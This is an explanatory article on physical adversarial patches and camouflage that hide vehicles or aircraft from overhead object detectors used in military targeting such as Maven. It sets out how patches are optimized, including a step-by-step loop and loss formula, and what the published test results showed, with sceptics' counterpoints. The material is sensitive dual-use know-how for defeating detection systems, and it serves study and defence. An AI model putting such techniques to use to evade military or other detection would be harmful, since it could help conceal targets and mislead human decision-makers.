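# Physical adversarial attacks on military overhead-image recognition and the risks of automated targeting

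## How software reads overhead images and how it can be fooled

Armed forces watch the ground with cameras on drones, aircraft and satellites, which produce images faster than people can look at them. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from its satellites. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Militaries have responded with automatic target recognition, software that identifies military objects in sensor data. For images, this software usually relies on an object detector, a model trained on labelled examples to draw a box around each object and name it.

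Someone who understands how such models work can design an input that makes them give a wrong answer, which researchers call an adversarial attack. The attacker may alter the image file itself or place an object in the camera's view, such as a printed sheet on the roof of a truck. Whether an army could use such objects to hide real vehicles, or to make a targeting system report vehicles that do not exist, depends partly on the model and partly on what happens to its output.

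### From the camera to the strike

More is public about the targeting software from Project Maven, an American effort, than about any other. It began in 2017, when Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, launched a Pentagon team to apply deep learning to drone video. Pierson, who once directed analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery, explains in *Sensing the Threat* why Maven succeeded where earlier attempts had struggled. The target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s faltered when weather, lighting or terrain changed, which reinforced a belief that only people could interpret a complex scene. Maven was limited to one narrow job, finding and labelling objects in video, and its engineers kept revising the models against live mission data. Google helped at the start but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested,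 and Palantir, a data-integration company, stepped in.

Sources use the name "Maven" differently. CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole Pentagon programme, including the detectors, and "Maven Smart System" for the Palantir platform on which users see what the detectors have found. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) instead refers to a "now-defunct" Project Maven from which the platform grew. The difference between detector and platform matters here because a pattern on a truck affects the detector, and the platform displays whatever the detector gives it.

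Suppose a drone photographs a truck at the edge of a wood. People have already chosen where to send the drone, which examples to train the computer-vision model on, and how high its confidence must be before a box appears. The model receives the image and marks the truck, and the Maven Smart System shows the mark as a yellow box on a user's screen.

An analyst now decides whether the label is right, which is the first human decision about this truck. The box alone may not provide enough evidence. Pierson points out that "tank" is often a good enough label for intelligence analysis, while targeting may require telling a Russian T-72 tank from a Russian T-90, because the difference has operational, legal and escalation implications. The analyst can check other evidence in the same interface, including radar, intercepted signals and documents. By 2024 the version that US Central Command used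 for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources.

If the truck goes forward as a target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person selects one, orders the strike and watches the result through the surveillance feeds. CSIS bases this description on the Pentagon's public demonstrations, where all of these steps happen on one platform. Much less is public about what a commander sees in a real operation and how long he or she has to look.

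Far fewer people now work in this chain. In the US 18th Airborne Corps' exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than two thousand. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, gives a critic's version of the same process as a fictional case in six stages, from sensor data to post-strike assessment. A human must approve each important step, but the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against a suspect, skips some of it and confirms the software's rating. The case is not evidence about any real strike, but it shows how a required approval can add little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

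The design of this chain also leaves a gap, because the analyst's task is only to confirm or reject the boxes the software draws. An analyst will check a harmless truck that has been boxed by mistake, but nobody will check a truck the software missed unless someone happens to study that frame or another sensor points to the same spot. Hiding from a detector could therefore be worth an adversary's effort even when reviewers are careful.

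Pierson, who wants far more automation, complains that US intelligence and defence organisations still scan most overhead imagery by hand, and that they treat a model's output as advice even where the model does better than people. Where that is still true, a pattern that fools a detector is of little use to its maker.

### Maven at the end of 2026

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown despite that caution. A Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Officials there also credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport, was already using it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's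 *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The whole Marine Corps, including reserves, has had access since 1 October; before that, only selected units did. The system combines feeds that include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

Maven is now used for much more than finding vehicles. The head of the Pentagon's AI office says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Large language models now work on top of the detections, and a former Maven technology chief at the NGA has described them taking in thousands of detections and finding patterns over time. Detection errors can therefore carry over into later analysis, since a truck that the detector missed will also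 be missing from any summary a language model writes from the detections. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which managed the platform, nevertheless described it in terms of its original purpose, as a tool to "fuse sensor data for real-time object detection".

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that the Maven platform become a program of record by the end of September, with a dedicated budget line and a place in the department's five-year plan (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers. Feinberg also moved administration of the platform from the NGA to the CDAO. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion to widen access to the platform.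 Its first contract with Palantir for the system, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years.

On 13 November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order to replace the term "AI" across the government. The Pentagon said existing programmes would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Eleven days later, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites Feinberg's directive as a reason for the platform's growth, but does not report that its change to a program of record was complete.

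Under the arrangement that Feinberg ended, the NGA produced the computer-vision models. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that it was still unclear to her what would happen to the NGA's share. A former senior defence official said the platform could in theory move from proposing targets for people to review to "doing targeting off of it", which would be "a big deal". That move would also shift the points in the chain where a person can catch a bad label.

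### What a detector outputs and how researchers score it

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box, a category and a confidence score. Four numbers define the box by giving the coordinates of two opposite corners. The score, from 0 to 1, is the model's estimate of the chance that the box holds an object. Researchers often call it the objectness score, although some detectors calculate objectness separately and combine it with a score for the category. Whoever sets up the system picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the system displays only boxes that score above it.

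A false negative is a real target that the detector misses, and a false positive is a report of a target where there is none. Lowering the threshold helps the detector find some of the trucks it missed, but it also mistakes more sheds and boulders for trucks.

Because results depend so much on the threshold, researchers usually report average precision, which covers all thresholds at once. They count a box as correct if its category is right and it overlaps the true outline well enough, commonly when the shared area is at least half of the area the two cover together. They then rank all the boxes by score and go down the list, keeping track of precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Take a test image with four trucks, in which a detector draws five boxes:

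| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision adds up the precision at each row where recall rises, weighted by the size of the rise. Here that gives 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth truck adds nothing because it never received a box. A perfect detector would score 1. When there are several categories of object, researchers average the scores across them to get mean average precision. Benchmarks apply the same principle to test sets of thousands of objects, though the exact formula varies slightly between them.

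### Changing the file or changing the scene

In its original form, an adversarial attack is a small calculation. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) defines it as finding, for an image *x* and a model *f*, the smallest change *δ* that makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) differ from *f*(*x*), while the size of *δ* stays below a limit *ε*. If the limit is low enough, a person doesn't notice the change. The survey collects 69 papers on attacks that work outside the computer. Its five authors all held posts at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, so interest in these attacks is not only American.

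A digital attack changes the image file after the camera has taken the picture. The attacker controls every pixel and tests the attack under the conditions it was designed for. A physical attack changes the scene that the sensor records. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a computer calculates, and light, shadow, creases and rotation alter the printed pattern further before it reaches the lens. Wang and colleagues conclude that digital attacks rarely stay effective outside the laboratory, which is reason enough to distrust any claim about military systems that rests only on edited image files.

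The most common physical form is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that a computer has optimised to fool a model. Wang and colleagues also describe camouflage that covers a whole object, and projected light or lasers. In overhead images the background is the ground, so an attacker can also lay a pattern beside a vehicle. Wang and colleagues restrict physical attacks to the target's surface because, they argue, nobody can alter a background such as the sky, an argument that fits a camera at street level.

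An adversary with access to the opponent's network could edit or delete the image files, but few will have that access. The Maven Smart System runs on classified networks, and images pass from sensor to detector inside them. An outsider cannot reach the file, the model or the screen, so the only input it can change is the light, heat or radar echo that travels from the ground to the sensor. An army can change that input because it controls the ground where its own vehicles stand. Camouflage nets and dummy tanks deceive human observers in the same way.

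The outsider also does not know the model. In a white-box attack, the designer knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data, and can compute which change to each pixel would lower the detector's score fastest, then repeat that step many times. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge. Wang and colleagues allow the attacker to send the model test images and learn from its outputs, but an enemy is very unlikely to be able to query a fielded military detector. The remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker builds the pattern against a substitute, such as a public detector, and hopes that it also works on the secret one. This may work because models trained on similar pictures often share weaknesses, but how well patterns transfer to military detectors is one of the main points in dispute.

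Researchers usually summarise an attack by its success rate, which can overstate the attack's effect. Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold finds 80 of 100 trucks photographed from the air. With a patch on every truck, it finds 20 of those 80 and no others. The attack has removed 60 of 80 detections, a success rate of 75 per cent. Counting every missed truck would give 80 per cent, but that includes 20 trucks the detector missed without the patch. Now suppose each patch is replaced with a plain board of the same size, known as a size-matched control, and the detector finds 60 of the original 80 trucks. The board has a success rate of 25 per cent because it covers part of the vehicle, so the pattern accounts for only the other 50 percentage points. Without such a control, researchers cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the truck.

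Average precision and success rate can also give different impressions of the same event. If a patch lowers the score of the second of the four trucks in the table from 0.90 to 0.30, average precision falls from 0.69 to 0.57, which looks modest. But at a threshold of 0.5, the operator now sees two trucks instead of three, so the success rate is one in three. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 brings back the hidden truck, along with the false alarm at 0.40. A defender who suspects patches can always do this, but it takes more of the analysts' time.

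Besides hiding an object, an attacker may want to create a false positive with a decoy that draws attention or missile fire, or to make the detector assign the wrong category, for example by labelling a launcher as a lorry. Wang and colleagues call an attack targeted when it must produce one particular wrong answer, and consider this harder than causing just any error.

### How much ground a pixel covers

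A pattern can fool the software only if the camera can resolve it. The usual measure of resolution is ground sample distance, the length of ground that one image pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down, it equals the camera's height above the ground multiplied by the width of a sensor pixel, divided by the focal length of the lens.

A small drone at 100 metres, with 3-micrometre sensor pixels and a 10-millimetre lens, has a ground sample distance of 3 centimetres. A truck 6 metres long and 2.4 metres wide fills 200 by 80 pixels, and a sheet one metre square on its roof covers about 1,100 pixels, enough to show a fairly intricate design. A satellite at 600 kilometres, with 7-micrometre pixels and a focal length of 14 metres, has a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres, typical of sharp commercial satellite images. The same truck fills only 20 by 8 pixels and the sheet covers about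 11. Any design on the sheet finer than a few coarse blotches blurs into an average colour.

Ground sample distance depends on the lens and sensor as well as height. A drone at 5,000 metres with a 500-millimetre lens and the same sensor also reaches 3 centimetres, before accounting for haze and vibration. A claim that an attack "works from the air" therefore means little without the ground sample distance, and a result at 3 centimetres may not hold at 30.

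People who accept these definitions still disagree about the danger. Researchers who build such patterns say the patterns have already made overhead detectors miss real objects, and that militaries should treat them as a practical threat. Sceptics reply that these successes come from tests with known models, low flights and single cameras, and that an army would gain far less from the patterns against a secret detector, several kinds of sensor and a human reviewer. Critics of AI targeting worry about the software even when there is no pattern on the ground, because they believe it makes too many mistakes and that hurried people pass them on. Its defenders believe it lets analysts weigh more evidence and choose targets better.

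## The case that patterns on the ground can defeat overhead detectors

Researchers who consider the threat real start from the gap in the targeting chain, where an operator reviews only what the software has picked out. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, argue that this makes an aircraft easier to hide from a drone. A camouflage net must cover the whole aircraft and may still show the outline of a large one, while a pattern aimed at the software might need to cover only a small part. Most of the researchers work for TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, and two work for the Dutch defence ministry. They write as possible users of the method and call it a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage.

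### First tests, on edited images

Two years earlier, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, had run what they believed was the first such test on satellite pictures in visible light. They attacked a classifier, a model that gives a whole picture one label, such as "hospital" or "crop field", instead of drawing boxes around the objects in it. They picked 66 places that satellites had photographed at least eight times in good light and with little cloud, and kept only pictures that the model labelled correctly. They pasted an opaque square into the middle of each picture, with colours tuned by computer to make the model give one particular wrong label. The same square had to work for every picture of a place, although crops, shadows and light changed between satellite passes.

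The squares represented surfaces 30 to 50 metres across. Squares designed from a single picture made the model give the chosen label in 11.9 to 19.2 per cent of cases, and larger squares did better. Squares designed from four pictures of the place succeeded in 31.3 to 53.1 per cent of cases. The model gave a wrong label, chosen or not, to up to 67.3 per cent of the pictures it had previously got right. Some of those errors probably came from the square hiding the centre of the scene, but Czaja and colleagues report no results for a plain square for comparison. The rate for the chosen label is better evidence that the pattern itself had an effect, since a plain square would rarely make the model give a particular label such as "hospital".

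The attack weakened as the square filled fewer pixels. One square that worked on the first view of a helipad failed on a second, almost identical view. Czaja and colleagues left radar and other sensors for later work, and said that digital results like theirs still needed testing in the physical world.

Adhikari and colleagues attacked a detector and included the size-matched control that the earlier study lacked. They used a version of YOLOv2, from a family of fast public detectors common in this literature, trained on satellite and Google Earth images. They optimised patterns on 2,200 images of aircraft and tested them on 850 others. They treated the detector's output on the unaltered images as correct, which set the baseline average precision at 100 per cent. A patch a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the box around the aircraft, covering 1 per cent of the box, cut average precision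 to 37.8 per cent. A patch of random noise the same size cut it only to 94.0 per cent, so about 6 points of the drop came from covering part of the aircraft and another 56 from the pattern.

Doubling the width and height of the patch lowered average precision to 5.6 per cent. With the detector set so that one in five of its detections was a false alarm, this larger patch hid every aircraft in the test. But random noise of the same size lowered average precision to 52.3 per cent, so about half the effect came from covering the aircraft. A patch laid beside the plane was much less effective, lowering average precision only to 83.3 per cent, against 99.0 for noise. A patch in muted colours was also much less effective. A single pattern worked on different types of aircraft, which would matter to an air force that had to print it in bulk.

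The team did not print the patch, but they expected a printed one to behave similarly. They had simulated rotation, noise and changes of contrast while designing it, and printed patches had already hidden people from detectors in other researchers' tests.

### How a computer designs a patch

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), working at two Australian universities, did print their patches. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, they tried to hide cars from YOLOv3, a successor to the Dutch team's detector, which they had retrained on about 20,000 overhead pictures of cars. They gave themselves full, or white-box, access to the detector. They argued that such access is sometimes realistic, because a detector's owner may have taken it from an open-source project or an attacker may obtain a closed one and reverse-engineer it, and that it shows a defender the worst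 an attacker could do.

Their method adapts one that other researchers had used to hide people from surveillance cameras, and it runs in a loop:

1. The researchers photograph the place where they want to hide cars. They run the detector on the photographs, keep the boxes that score at least 0.5, and delete the false positives by hand.
2. The computer starts with a patch of random colours.
3. It pastes the patch into each photograph, on or around every car, using the boxes to find the right spot.
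4. It varies the pasted copies at random. Small changes of size and angle stand in for errors in printing and placing, while changes of brightness and contrast, with some added noise, stand in for imperfect ink and shifting daylight. In one version it also adds simulated sun, rain, snow, fog or autumn leaves to the whole picture.
5. The detector processes the altered picture. The computer combines the resulting scores with two penalties on the patch to get one number, the loss, which is high while the attack is failing.
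6. The computer shifts the colours of the patch slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and returns to step 3.

The detector stays the same throughout. In ordinary training a computer adjusts a model until it copes with the pictures, whereas here it adjusts part of the pictures until the model stops coping. The loss for one photograph, with *P* standing for the patch, is

*L*(*P*) = max(*S*) + *δ* · NPS(*P*) + *γ* · TV(*P*)

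*S* is the set of objectness scores that the detector produces for that photograph, so the first term is the highest of them. If a photograph has cars at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the computer first lowers the 0.95. Once that score drops below 0.90, the second car has the highest score and the computer lowers that one instead. Over many rounds, all three scores fall.

NPS, the non-printability score, is the sum of the distances between each pixel's colour in the patch and the nearest colour a printer can produce. Without this term, the computer could choose screen colours that cannot be printed. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) extends this work by measuring the colours that real inks can reach.

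Total variation (TV) is the sum of the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for a speckled patch and low for a patch of smooth blotches, which a distant camera can still resolve.

The weights *δ* and *γ* set how much hiding power the designer gives up for a patch that survives printing and photography. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried a range of smoothness weights on patterns for hiding aircraft. With too little smoothing, a pattern lost much of its effect when printed and photographed, and with too much, it became too simple to work.

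### Printed patches on real cars

Du and colleagues tested a sheet for the car's roof, about the size of an A0 poster, and a set of narrow strips laid on the ground around the car, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the vehicle. They first pasted both into test photographs. On a side street, the roof patch lowered the detector's scores for the cars by 71 per cent on average and the strips lowered them by 81 per cent, while random patterns of the same sizes lowered them by 29 and 22 per cent. In a car park, where the cars stood too close together for strips, the roof patch lowered scores by 88 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a random one.

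Roof patches designed with simulated weather did worse than those designed without it, even on test pictures to which the researchers had added weather.

The researchers then printed the patterns and filmed three of their own cars, one grey, one white and one blue. They filmed the street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and the car park from a drone at 60 metres. In the car park, two cars that scored above 0.9 without patches scored 0.315 and 0.396 with patches on their roofs. On the street, strips placed around one car lowered its score from 0.914 to 0.288. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would not have shown an operator any of these three cars.

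Those scores come from single pictures that the paper uses as illustrations. The averages over all the video frames vary much more. In the table, 0.25 means that a car's score with the patch was a quarter of its score without it.

| Place | Car | Patch | Conditions | Share of score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.251 |
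| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.255 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Strips | Parked, sun | 0.429 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.286 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.285 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.197 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Strips | Parked, sun | 0.748 |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.509 |
| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.208 |
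| Car park, 60 m | White | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.746 |

Du and colleagues report that scores fell by 25 to 85 per cent, although the largest fall among these averages is 80 per cent. If every car had scored 0.9 without a patch, the average with one would drop below 0.5 in nine of the eleven rows. The two exceptions both involve the white car. Its roof patch worked well on the street and poorly in the car park, in sunlight both times. Height, camera and pattern all differed between the two places, so it is unclear from the figures which mattered. The strips worked better than the roof patch in edited images but worse on the real street. The picture of the strips also makes them look more effective than they were on average, because the car in it kept 0.288 of its score, while the averages for strips are 0.429 and 0.748.

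This is good evidence that a printed pattern can hide a real car from a known detector at the height of a low drone, but it has gaps. The filmed tests included no printed random pattern, so only the edited images separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof. The team also used a computer to design each patch from photographs of the same street or car park where they later used it. The video of patched cars totals less than four minutes, partly because drone flights need approval from the aviation authorities.

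Du and colleagues nevertheless present the work as a warning about satellites, and their abstract describes a "palpable threat" to the networks that process satellite images. They did not test the attack from a satellite. Their camera went no higher than 60 metres, and they used weather effects to approximate how the atmosphere alters a picture taken from orbit.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used the same loss and the same roof and strip designs as Du and colleagues against a YOLOv3 car detector. They too found that strips worked better in edited images, that roof patches worked better outdoors, and that simulated weather did not help. They credit the roof patch's success to its staying in view. But they report that cars with roof patches kept between 0.197 and 0.343 of their scores, which are exactly the lowest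 and highest values for roof patches on Du and colleagues' street, so the paper cannot count as independent confirmation.

### Other models, other attacks

A single vulnerable detector could easily be replaced, so showing a general threat requires evidence from many models. The broadest evidence comes from *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023), a survey and benchmark mostly by the group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an that wrote *CBA*. It tests widely used classifiers and detectors against natural disturbances, such as fog, rain, snow and sensor noise, and against deliberate attacks made with full knowledge of the model.

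Classifiers fared worst. AutoAttack, a standard battery of digital attacks, cut the accuracy of every classifier to below 0.05 per cent on a collection of aerial scenes. But these attacks edit the image file directly, so the result is weak evidence of what patterns on the ground can do.

Their detector results have more bearing on an army choosing software. YOLOv5 ranked first on clean images and under six of the seven natural disturbances. It came first under none of the four patch attacks, and for the two that put the pattern outside the target it was missing from the top five. A different detector held up best against each of the four:

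| Patch attack | Most robust detector |
|---|---|
| Design first made to hide people from cameras | Swin Transformer |
| Size-adapting patch on the target | Cascade R-CNN |
| The same method, patch beside the target | Faster R-CNN |
| Background pattern from *CBA* | VarifocalNet |

So the detector that copes best with bad weather may not resist patches, and a detector that resists one patch may do poorly against another. The ranking shows only which models were least affected, not whether they would still be usable. In a news release quoted in TUN's *Study Reveals AI in Remote Sensing is Highly Susceptible to Attacks*, Lian said it is "crucial for developers and users of these technologies to be aware" of the weaknesses.

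### Patterns that never touch the target

In both the Dutch and the Australian work, patterns beside the target worked less well than patterns on it when tested outside the designers' own training loop. This is a problem for attackers, who would rather not attach a sheet to an aircraft. *Contextual Background Attack* (CBA) is the strongest answer so far. Lian and colleagues noticed that detectors rely heavily on the ground around an aircraft, and that a pattern works better when it is large and close to the target. They therefore cut the outline of a plane out of the patch and had the computer colour only the rest. The resulting sheet surrounds the aircraft, which needs no paint.

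They designed such sheets against 20 detectors and photographed 18 model aircraft on them, at a scale of 1:400. They counted any confidence below 0.2 as zero. Without a sheet, the detectors' average confidence ranged from 0.71 to almost 1. They list results for every aircraft for 16 of the detectors. Ten of these found no aircraft when tested with the sheet designed against them, and the highest average confidence among the other six was 0.438. Changing the light and viewing angle did not restore detection. To check whether size and position alone explained the effect, the team put a rival method's pattern in the same place at the same size, and it barely affected the detector.

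The sheets also worked on some detectors they were not designed for, which partly answers the objection that an attacker will not know the military model. A sheet designed against the smallest version of YOLOv5 completely blinded seven other detectors. But the results depended heavily on which detector the sheet was designed against and which it was used on. The same sheet left a larger version of YOLOv5 with an average confidence of 0.391, and a sheet designed against the older YOLOv2 had almost no effect on newer YOLO models. An attacker without access to the real detector would have no sure way of knowing which substitute to design against.

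At 1:400 scale, a 40-metre aircraft is 10 centimetres long. A full-size version of the sheet beneath it would be a painted parking apron wider than the plane. Lian and colleagues did not build one, but an air base could in principle, and aircraft could come and go on it. According to Woo and Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) worked on the problem of size by designing a background patch that balanced effect against area, aiming for patterns that could not be shrunk without weakening them.

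### Camouflage for the whole vehicle

The patches described so far are garish, and a person who looked at the image would probably wonder about them. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, tried to fool the detector without making a human viewer suspicious. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work, and two of its researchers were on the team.

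One method uses an image generator to recolour the entire vehicle while preserving its shape. The generator first learns to make the vehicle resemble either the ground right next to it or an object typical of that kind of scene, such as trees for a car park. The second option exists because a vehicle that matched only its immediate surroundings would need repainting whenever it moved. In a second stage, the generator also learns to lower a known detector's confidence, with a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage colours.

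The overhead tests used aerial photographs from New Zealand with a ground sample distance of 12.5 centimetres, several times coarser than images from a low-flying drone. At that resolution, a 4.5-metre car is 36 pixels long. Faster R-CNN detected unaltered cars with an average precision of 98.3 per cent. Recolouring the cars to match the adjoining ground cut this to 18.3 per cent, and recolouring them to match the type of scene cut it to 27.5 per cent. For a newer detector, ViTDet, average precision fell from 97.8 per cent to 13.7 and 11.1 per cent respectively. Two earlier patch methods, which alter only part of the car, left Faster R-CNN at 89.2 and 96.5 per cent on the same photographs.

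The camouflage also worked against models that were not used to design it. The scores of two YOLO-family detectors fell from above 95 per cent to between 19 and 39 per cent. Fang and colleagues also asked multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, whether a vehicle was present in the image. Their accuracy dropped from 96.3 per cent to about 11 per cent, so a second check by a general-purpose model would have found few of these cars.

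All of those figures come from edited images. In a small physical test, the team 3D-printed model cars, projected the camouflage onto them and photographed them with a smartphone. Detection confidence fell clearly. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for a vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its surface material or changes in viewpoint, all of which would matter for paint on a real truck. They also asked people which of three methods best matched the reference scenery, but did not test whether an analyst would overlook the car. Their method won 53 per cent of the choices when the camouflage imitated the ground beside the car and 85 per cent when it imitated the type of scene.

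### The wider case about satellites

Jingjie He, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, treats these patterns as part of a larger set of methods for defeating someone else's AI. She focuses on arms control, where analysts use satellite images to watch for forbidden activity and increasingly want software to speed up the work. In *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, a presentation to a scientific conference on the nuclear test-ban treaty, He (2025) warned that faster analysis could be less accurate and less secure. Her article *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, returns to the subject and cites Czaja, Adhikari and Du.

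She distinguishes four threats. In data poisoning, an attacker slips misleading examples into a model's training data. In evasion, the attacker uses adversarial methods such as patches and camouflage against a finished model. Data inference is working out what the training data contained, and model extraction is copying the model. Her defences include control over access to the data and models, more robust models, closer monitoring of the satellite systems, better-informed staff, adaptable risk management, and plans for when things fail.

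US defence researchers share part of this concern. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (2026), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes manipulated satellite images as a threat to policy decisions and trust in geospatial intelligence, among other things. It examines how to detect a manipulated image and identify the kind of manipulation.

Adhikari and colleagues expect attack and defence to develop together, and were already building a tool to flag suspected patches for an operator. The research organisation RAND likewise suggests the Second World War race between radar and its countermeasures as a reference point for fragile military AI. On that view, a patch's failure against today's detector doesn't show that later patches will fail, because designers can improve them. The Australian results assume that the attacker has the detector,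 but He's list offers a way around this. Someone who extracted a working copy of a military model could run Du and colleagues' loop against the copy.

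## The case that the threat is smaller than the research suggests

An army with an exact copy of its opponent's detector would still have to print a pattern, lay it out in a real place and hope it worked on whatever camera passed overhead. Sceptics expect most such attempts to fail and say an army can usually deceive the software more cheaply by other means. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND give the fullest version of this case in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They complain that researchers often develop new attacks without asking whether anyone could carry them out. When they tried to reproduce published attacks, many worked but some did not, and they suspect that part of the literature consists of hand-picked examples.

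### A Jeep in the desert

The RAND team filmed a Jeep Wrangler driving among cabins, trees and other vehicles on a property in the California desert. A hired drone photographer followed it and recorded 22 video sequences from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres), mostly from the top of that range. Sun glare, dust from the wheels and trees that hid parts of the Jeep made the conditions harder than on Du and colleagues' street and car park.

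In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used three versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used public detector. They had retrained each on different overhead pictures: satellite images, cars photographed from aircraft, and a Humvee filmed from a drone. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detectors, although in a separate test on small pictures, RAND's digital attacks also did well without that knowledge.

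They designed the patches with a method by Lee and Kolter, whose printed patches had fooled detectors before. Du and colleagues' loop lowers the detector's highest objectness score, whereas Lee and Kolter's method raises the detector's overall error, which ordinary training lowers. That error rises both when the detector misses a vehicle and when it reports one that does not exist, so the optimization can succeed by causing either mistake.

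Zhang and colleagues report that the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three models when pasted into images. They were measuring average precision. Hartnett and colleagues also give average recall, and the two together look rather different. These are the results for the larger of their two patch sizes, with a random patch of the same size as the control:

| Detector retrained on | Precision, no patch | Precision, random patch | Precision, designed patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, random patch | Recall, designed patch |
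|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Cars from aircraft | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Humvee from a drone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The "nearly zero" scores mean that vehicles vanished for only one of the three detectors. The satellite detector scored almost nothing even without a patch. The car detector did stop finding cars, although the random patch had already removed much of its recall. The Humvee detector still drew a box on the Humvee nearly as often as before, but its precision collapsed because the patch made it report many objects that weren't there. Average recall counts boxes however low their scores, so an operator using a threshold of 0.5 would have missed some of those Humvees, and the Humvee's box does disappear in some of the sample images.

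The team then printed patches four feet (1.2 metres) square on matte paper, along with smaller ones on paper and fabric. They fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches distracted the detectors only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), because above that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues write that they could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. The two publications seem to describe the same trial, and both statements can be true. In the sample images from 100 feet, the detector mistakenly split the patched Jeep into two objects, but an operator would still have seen the Jeep marked.

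Hartnett and colleagues checked whether they had made a mistake. When they photographed the printed sheets close up with a phone, the detector reported many false objects, so printing had not ruined the patterns. Patches pasted into the desert footage by computer also worked. The team concluded that scale was the most likely cause of the failure. In software, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5 per cent of its size cancelled the attack. The change in scale was much larger for the printed sheets. The smaller patch designed on satellite images was 160 pixels wide, equivalent to 48 metres of ground at that resolution, and the team printed it 1.2 metres wide. The small drone camera described earlier, which captures 3 centimetres per pixel at 100 metres, would show that sheet about 33 pixels wide from 400 feet.

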